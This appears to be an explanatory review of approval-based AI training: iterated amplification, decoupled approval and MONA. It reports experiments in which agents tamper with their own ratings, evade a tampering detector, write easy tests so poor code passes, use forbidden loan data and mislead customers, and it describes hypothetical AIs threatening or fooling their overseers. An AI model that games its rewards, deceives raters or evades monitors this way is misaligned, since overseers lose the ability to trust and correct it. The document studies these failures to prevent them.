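He also dropped a safeguard he had proposed earlier, in which a slightly less intelligent filter checked everything the operator was about to read. The smarter learners could implicitly communicate with the filter, so its lower intelligence did not guarantee safety. A rebuttal from the second learner also would not help if the first threatened the operator, or broke into his computer and entered a high score before he heard the rebuttal.

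By 2018 Christiano was at OpenAI, where he tested a method based on imitation. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called it iterated amplification. A human expert, H, answers a question by splitting it into subquestions, giving these to copies of the current AI, X, and combining the results. X then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. Four processes run at the same time:

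1. H answers sample questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion and final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H.
3. H′ takes over H's role and, with X's help, answers many more questions.
4. X trains on these questions and answers.

X begins by answering at random, so its answers to H's subquestions are nonsense. But H can answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to answer those. H can then use X to help with slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer in turn. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H, although it may solve the problems quite differently.

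The method needs a human who can split a task into parts and do the smallest parts himself. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. The human could split this job into parts such as attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. He would also need to do the smallest parts, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

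In the experiments, a short program played H instead of a human, in five mathematical puzzles with known solutions. In one, X gets a table that sends each of 64 numbers to another of the 64, and has to work out where a given number will be after, for example, 13 steps. H asks X where the number is after 6 steps, asks where that result is after 6 more, and looks up the last step in the table. The other puzzles included finding the shortest path through a network and working out the value of a variable from a long chain of definitions.

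X learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though it saw answers only for the simplest lookups. X needed about twice as much computation per question. The number of calls to H ranged from about 6,000 for the chain of definitions to 24,000 for the shortest path, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

So training can work even when its target keeps changing and there is no external score to optimize. But Christiano and colleagues chose puzzles they knew how to split up, and they acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world problems.

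### Copying Hugh or pleasing him

X learned by imitation, but it could have learned from approval, as Arthur does. Hubinger (2020) compared the two methods in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. In imitative amplification, X learns to give the answer that H would give with X's help. With unlimited data, computing power and training time, the result is HCH. The safety of HCH depends on the people in it and how they answer questions.

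In approval-based amplification, the model X learns to give the answer that the human H, with X's help, would rate most highly. This method descends directly from Hugh and Arthur's bootstrapping. In general, it leads to a tree in which humans alternate with models trained to win their approval, rather than to HCH, where the tree is made up of humans. Hubinger thought it would be difficult to guarantee that such a tree is safe, because any of the models might game the ratings. Training directly rewards X for fooling H, and might also teach it to hide facts from him.

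Approval has advantages, though. People often recognize a good idea that they could never have had, so a model that aims for approval might find arguments no human would think of. It might also find worthless arguments that sound good. If their flaws take years to show, approval-based amplification will look better than it is.

Hubinger mentions that approval can still lead to HCH if H rates each answer by how close it is to the one he would have given before seeing it. But then a brilliant answer that H would not have thought of gets a low rating, so approval loses its main advantage.

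### Can many short thoughts replace a long one?

Both methods assume that people can split hard problems into pieces that someone can handle quickly. A good test case from *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a 2018 analysis of Christiano's approach, is whether you could solve a math textbook problem in 15 minutes by delegating to people who don't understand the material and have only 15 minutes each with the book.

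Christiano and colleagues argued that the copies of X don't have to work together efficiently. If ten copies do 10 percent better than one, X can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, and they don't compete for status or influence. To compare two designs for a transit system, H could ask separately about their usefulness, cost and risks, and split each of these questions into smaller ones. He would make the value judgments when he combined the answers, and X would learn those too.

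Yudkowsky was not persuaded. In a 2018 critique, he imagined copies who start out knowing only arithmetic and have only one day, long enough to learn algebra. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced technique for training neural networks. He thought they could do it only by blindly carrying out some larger program, and called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

The name comes from the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who produces sensible Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding the language. Yudkowsky added that if such a man ordered at a restaurant in Chinese, he couldn't make the order reflect his own tastes. Similarly, the good intentions of Hugh's copies have no influence on a plan that none of them understands.

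Christiano replied that a system turns against people because something in it is optimizing for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them without introducing the problem. He granted that well-meaning agents can still carry out harmful optimization together, and that amplification works only if it can add ability without causing this. He thought the real disagreement was about how far thinking can be split up, and hoped to settle it by experiment. The five puzzles couldn't settle it, because a program did all the splitting.

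### What the copies pass on

Mistakes can also build up from level to level. In the experiments, X was always a little less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was also a little less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below, because the team needed several correct answers from X.

Suppose each answer depends on two answers from the level below and X adds an error of 0.1 percent at every level. The error rate then grows from 0.1 percent to 0.3, 0.7, 1.5 and 3.1 percent over five levels. That is tolerable, but with ten levels and ten questions each, the answers would be useless unless the people in the tree caught most of the mistakes.

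Deliberate attacks are worse, because a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat might corrupt one copy of Hugh, who could then pass it on to the others. The more copies work on a problem, the more likely it is that one goes wrong. According to *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Christiano proposed limiting what each copy can read, so that researchers could check that none of the possible inputs corrupts him. He guessed that 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ inputs cover every two-word phrase, and 10³⁰ allow phrases of about seven words.

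But a Hugh who sees two words at a time can hardly use his common sense. Researchers could replace him with a table listing his response to each phrase, and they would have to work out in advance how to reason safely in such tiny steps. Much of the appeal of HCH was that a human would supply this common sense himself.

Christiano thought that even image recognition could be done under the restriction. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about an image the judge can't see. One debater says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then supports the claim about the ears by describing two lines that meet at an angle, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may inspect. He believed the honest debater could win quite easily. Three rounds are not much evidence, though, and pictures are easier to break into small parts than philosophical arguments.

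Yudkowsky also worried about imitation. He liked that a perfect copy of a good person would be just as good, which isn't true of a machine trained to win that person's approval. But he thought that a machine able to copy a person perfectly would need abilities well beyond that person's, and that building such a machine safely was the problem amplification was supposed to solve.

An imperfect copy might do the job but also do something else. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI writes a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also secretly sends cellphone signals. It's easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else.

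Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He hoped that a smarter overseer who could see some of the weaker agent's thinking would be able to spot the hidden extras, and that other techniques would find situations where an agent was likely to fail badly. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either proved impossible.

### Byrnes keeps Hugh and drops the copies

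In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes wants to keep the approval idea but drop iterated distillation and amplification (IDA, another name for Christiano's method), which he thinks would never produce an AI powerful enough to matter much. His main reason is that imitation can't replace learning. A woman who studies linear algebra for several weeks gradually becomes able to understand sentences that meant nothing to her at the start. A model that has finished training can't change in this way, so it would have to imitate the results of her learning without doing any.

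Byrnes predicts that a language model trained only on texts from before linear algebra existed could not make progress in the subject, even if it were given linear algebra textbooks. Other researchers replied that a model can write notes to itself, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write useful ones. Byrnes answered that the model would understand the notes no better than the textbooks.

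A commenter on the post about approval objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The result makes it harder to believe that such models can only repeat what people already know. It doesn't refute Byrnes's argument about imitation, because developers also train these models by reinforcement learning, and the solution may not have needed new concepts.

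Without amplification, Byrnes can rely only on the Hugh that Alex imagines, who can disapprove of a lie but doesn't know how to judge a plan in futuristic nanotechnology. Christiano proposed copies and assistants to help Hugh judge such plans.

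## What happened when approval-based training was tried on learning agents?

OpenAI's puzzles couldn't show whether an agent trained on approval would try to manipulate its ratings, because X learned by imitation. DeepMind researchers tested this in two later papers, which both cite Christiano's 2014 essay as a source of the approach.

Both papers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and gradually favors the actions that earn more. The program usually counts later rewards as well as the immediate one, so it can learn to give up some reward now to get more later.

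### Rating one action and taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, studied agents that can tamper with their own feedback. A supervisor rates each action with its long-term consequences in mind, so the agent only has to aim for a good rating on its current step. But if an action corrupts its own rating, the agent can still learn to take it.

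One remedy is for the agent to describe each action and wait for a rating before acting. Tampering then comes too late to affect that rating, but a human has to rate every step before the agent can take it. Uesato and colleagues got much the same effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other, called the query. The agent learns only from that rating. Christiano's loop already allowed this, since Hugh could rate actions Arthur hadn't taken.

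For example, a robot might be able to either clean the floor or lean on a button that adds 10 points to any rating it receives. The supervisor gives cleaning an 8 and leaning on the button a 2. If the robot learns from ratings of what it does, it gets 8 for cleaning and 12 for the button, so it learns to lean on the button. With decoupling, a robot that leans on the button half the time gets an average bonus of 5 points on every query, whichever action the query is about. It therefore gets an average of 13 for cleaning and 7 for the button. Cleaning stays 6 points ahead however often the robot leans on the button.

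The general argument uses the formula for adjusting the agent. If δ(*k*) is the supervisor's true rating of query *k*, *c* is the corruption, and π(*k*) is the probability that the agent chooses *k*, each adjustment is proportional to

(δ(*k*) + *c*) × ∇ log π(*k*)

The last factor is the direction in which to change the agent's parameters to make *k* more likely. Averaged over all the queries the agent might draw, this direction is zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 and making one action more likely makes others less likely. The corruption depends on the action the agent took, which it drew separately from *k*. So the average contribution of *c* is the average corruption multiplied by zero, and only the true ratings affect the average adjustment. A single adjustment can still be in the wrong direction, since a bonus reinforces whichever query was drawn with it.

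This proof assumes that the corruption is the same for every query. Christiano's example of an action that raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2 meets this condition, but a hack that makes Hugh love hacking does not. Uesato and colleagues call actions like this hack self-aggrandizing. They thought their assumption was too strong for many real situations, but suspected that decoupling might still work if the agent rarely tries self-aggrandizing actions.

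The invented ratings for NULL and HACK support this, at least if each hack wears off before the next step. An agent that hacks with probability *p* receives the average ratings Arthur predicted, so training makes hacking rarer if *p* starts below 0.5 and more common if it starts above 0.5. If the hack is permanent, one successful hack may spoil all later ratings.

### Apples and movable ratings

Uesato and colleagues tried the method in a simulated 3D room where the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large one, worth 10, lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should pick up the small ones first.

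The room also contains the agent's feedback. The distance between two blocks on the floor represents the latest score, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent read ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return (points from apples) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
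| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval results come from agents trained with the formula above. With another common learning method, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 percent.

Most of the improvement came before decoupling. An agent that aimed only for immediate approval collected apples and did not seek out blocks, but if it came across a block on the way, it threw it for a higher score and then went back to collecting. This fits Wei Dai's exchange with Christiano, in which a short-sighted agent was dangerous only if it could attack in a single step. Uesato and colleagues expected real agents to choose larger actions, such as giving an instruction to another program, and one such action could start a sequence of tampering.

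They also tried punishing tampering directly, using a neural network trained to detect it. The network caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to evade it by moving the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84 percent of episodes, and in 46 percent it did so undetected. By contrast, the supervisor in the approval experiments did nothing to discourage tampering.

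However, that supervisor was a neural network that was very good at the task. It had already learned to collect apples from secure rewards, and it could rate actions for about 100 million steps. A human would be slower and less accurate, and would have to imagine the results of queries that the agent never carried out. The figures are also averages of only two training runs, although the approval agents' tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs.

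### Training without a view of later rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models. Its senior author, Rohin Shah, had argued with Turner about whether a rater could be good enough. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", meaning that the training is short-sighted but the overseer who gives the approval looks ahead.

The authors wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. They worried most about hacks that take several steps, because an early step can undermine the checks on later ones, and the whole plan may be too strange for a human to recognize as cheating.

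In a situation *s*, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action *a* with the highest immediate reward plus all the reward expected afterwards. MONA instead favors the action that maximizes

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps aren't counted, so the agent has no incentive to set up a hack now that would earn it reward later, even if it knows how and the overseer would never notice. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, because the forecast is part of its reward.

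The simplest of the three test environments is a small grid where the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. For illustration, an agent that pushes in one box as intended in 6 steps scores 0.94, while one that takes 20 steps to block the camera and push in both boxes scores 1.80. Agents trained the ordinary way learn to block the camera. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns no immediate points, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole sees no use in it. The MONA agent pushed in one box and didn't block the camera.

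The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each had two steps. In one, the model turned a description of a programming problem into ten tests and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. For example, a program that always answers "True" will pass as an isosceles triangle detector if every test uses an isosceles triangle. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests like these and poor programs that passed them. The MONA model received less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, and they thought this affected its learning in subtle ways.

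In the other environment, the model summarized a loan application and then made a decision from the summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to use information that the rules forbade. With MONA, it did not, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without that information.

In all three environments, the two methods received the same feedback, including the overseer's ratings of each step. So rating the steps wasn't enough to prevent hacking when training also passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

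In the grid, the researchers varied how far ahead the agent looked and how accurate the forecasts were. Looking further ahead made hacking more likely. With noisier forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise there was some distance at which it did well without hacking.

Results from another environment, in which two agents bid in auctions, were inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude and MONA to prevent it, but the agents never settled on collusion under either method.

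### When the overseer looks at the results

The most important result for Arthur came when Farquhar and colleagues changed how the overseer forms his approval. Instead of asking for a judgment of the loan summary, they had a frozen model, one that no longer learned, make the decision, and used the reward it earned as the approval for the summary. The agent was still short-sighted, but the bad behavior returned. It learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use the forbidden information.

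In 2014, Christiano suggested that Arthur could imagine Hugh with the benefit of hindsight. In the loan environment, hindsight removed the protection MONA was supposed to provide, because an overseer who waits to see how things turn out gives the agent a reason to arrange outcomes that look good to him.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, the safest overseer judges a step by whether it would help him finish the task himself, but this requires him to be able to do the whole task. They expected that it would often be better for him to judge how useful the step looks if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. He could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from cheating. Amplification has a similar weakness as a source of better ratings, because Hugh has to know that his assistants are answering the question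 he meant to ask. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases his approval on that, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

But an overseer who relies on foresight can be fooled too. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a chatbot that advised shoppers, using a larger language model to play the customer. When the customer rated the advice immediately, training made the customer more satisfied but led to worse purchases. One chatbot recommended two televisions to a customer who wanted 8K resolution, though neither had it. When the customer saw a simulation of the purchase before rating the advice, the chatbot learned to say that none of the televisions qualified. In a study with human participants, this training also led to better choices and higher satisfaction.

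Farquhar and colleagues replied that hindsight helps with deception in a single step but allows hacks that take several steps. They thought that, for future superhuman systems, it would be safer to keep relying on the overseer's foresight and deal with single-step deception by other means. The two experiments are compatible, because the shopping chatbot could not change a television's resolution, so the simulation exposed its lie, whereas the loan agent could influence the decision that produced its own rating. Hindsight seems useful when the agent can't affect the evidence the overseer will see, but that is hard to guarantee with a very capable agent.

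### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. Even in the programming environment, the model could cheat by writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. They argued that such hacks are usually easier to spot if designers keep each step small enough to evaluate, but they didn't know how small the steps would have to be for a very capable agent.

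Judging a chatbot one reply at a time doesn't prevent cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports experiments in which a model wrote single replies and a second model, trained to predict people's preferences, scored them. The first model learned tricks that raised its score, such as asking several questions in one reply. When the researchers trained it on whole conversations instead, it used some of the same tricks. So short-sighted training isn't the only cause of the cheating, and training on longer exchanges doesn't eliminate it.

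A MONA agent also misses good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because the overseer wouldn't have approved of it. The same limit stopped Arthur from sacrificing his queen.

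The limit is looser than it sounds. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the forecasts correctly state how well an expert would do from each position, a MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. It can try out every available action and take the one that leaves the expert in the best position, including actions the expert wouldn't have thought of. With perfect forecasts it would play perfectly, but accurate forecasts are hard to get.

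The MONA paper did not recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025. It argued that developers could still notice and correct reward hacking before it did serious harm, so the loss of ability wasn't worth it. That argument has since weakened. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and coordinated cyberattacks. The evidence was mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often, but they cheat in more sophisticated ways.

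### Replacing the perfect overseer

In the main camera experiment, the overseer's forecasts came from an exact calculation of how a well-behaved agent would perform. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to replace these with forecasts closer to those of a real overseer. Heath first checked the original data from a neural-network version of the experiment. Ordinary training ended with the agent hacking in 91.5 percent of cases, while MONA ended with no hacking and the intended behavior in 99.9 percent.

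Heath then trained two simple classifiers on examples of behavior in the grid. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behavior, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time.

Heath warned against taking the absence of hacking as proof of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. He trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. With longer training, the agents might learn to do the task or to block the camera.
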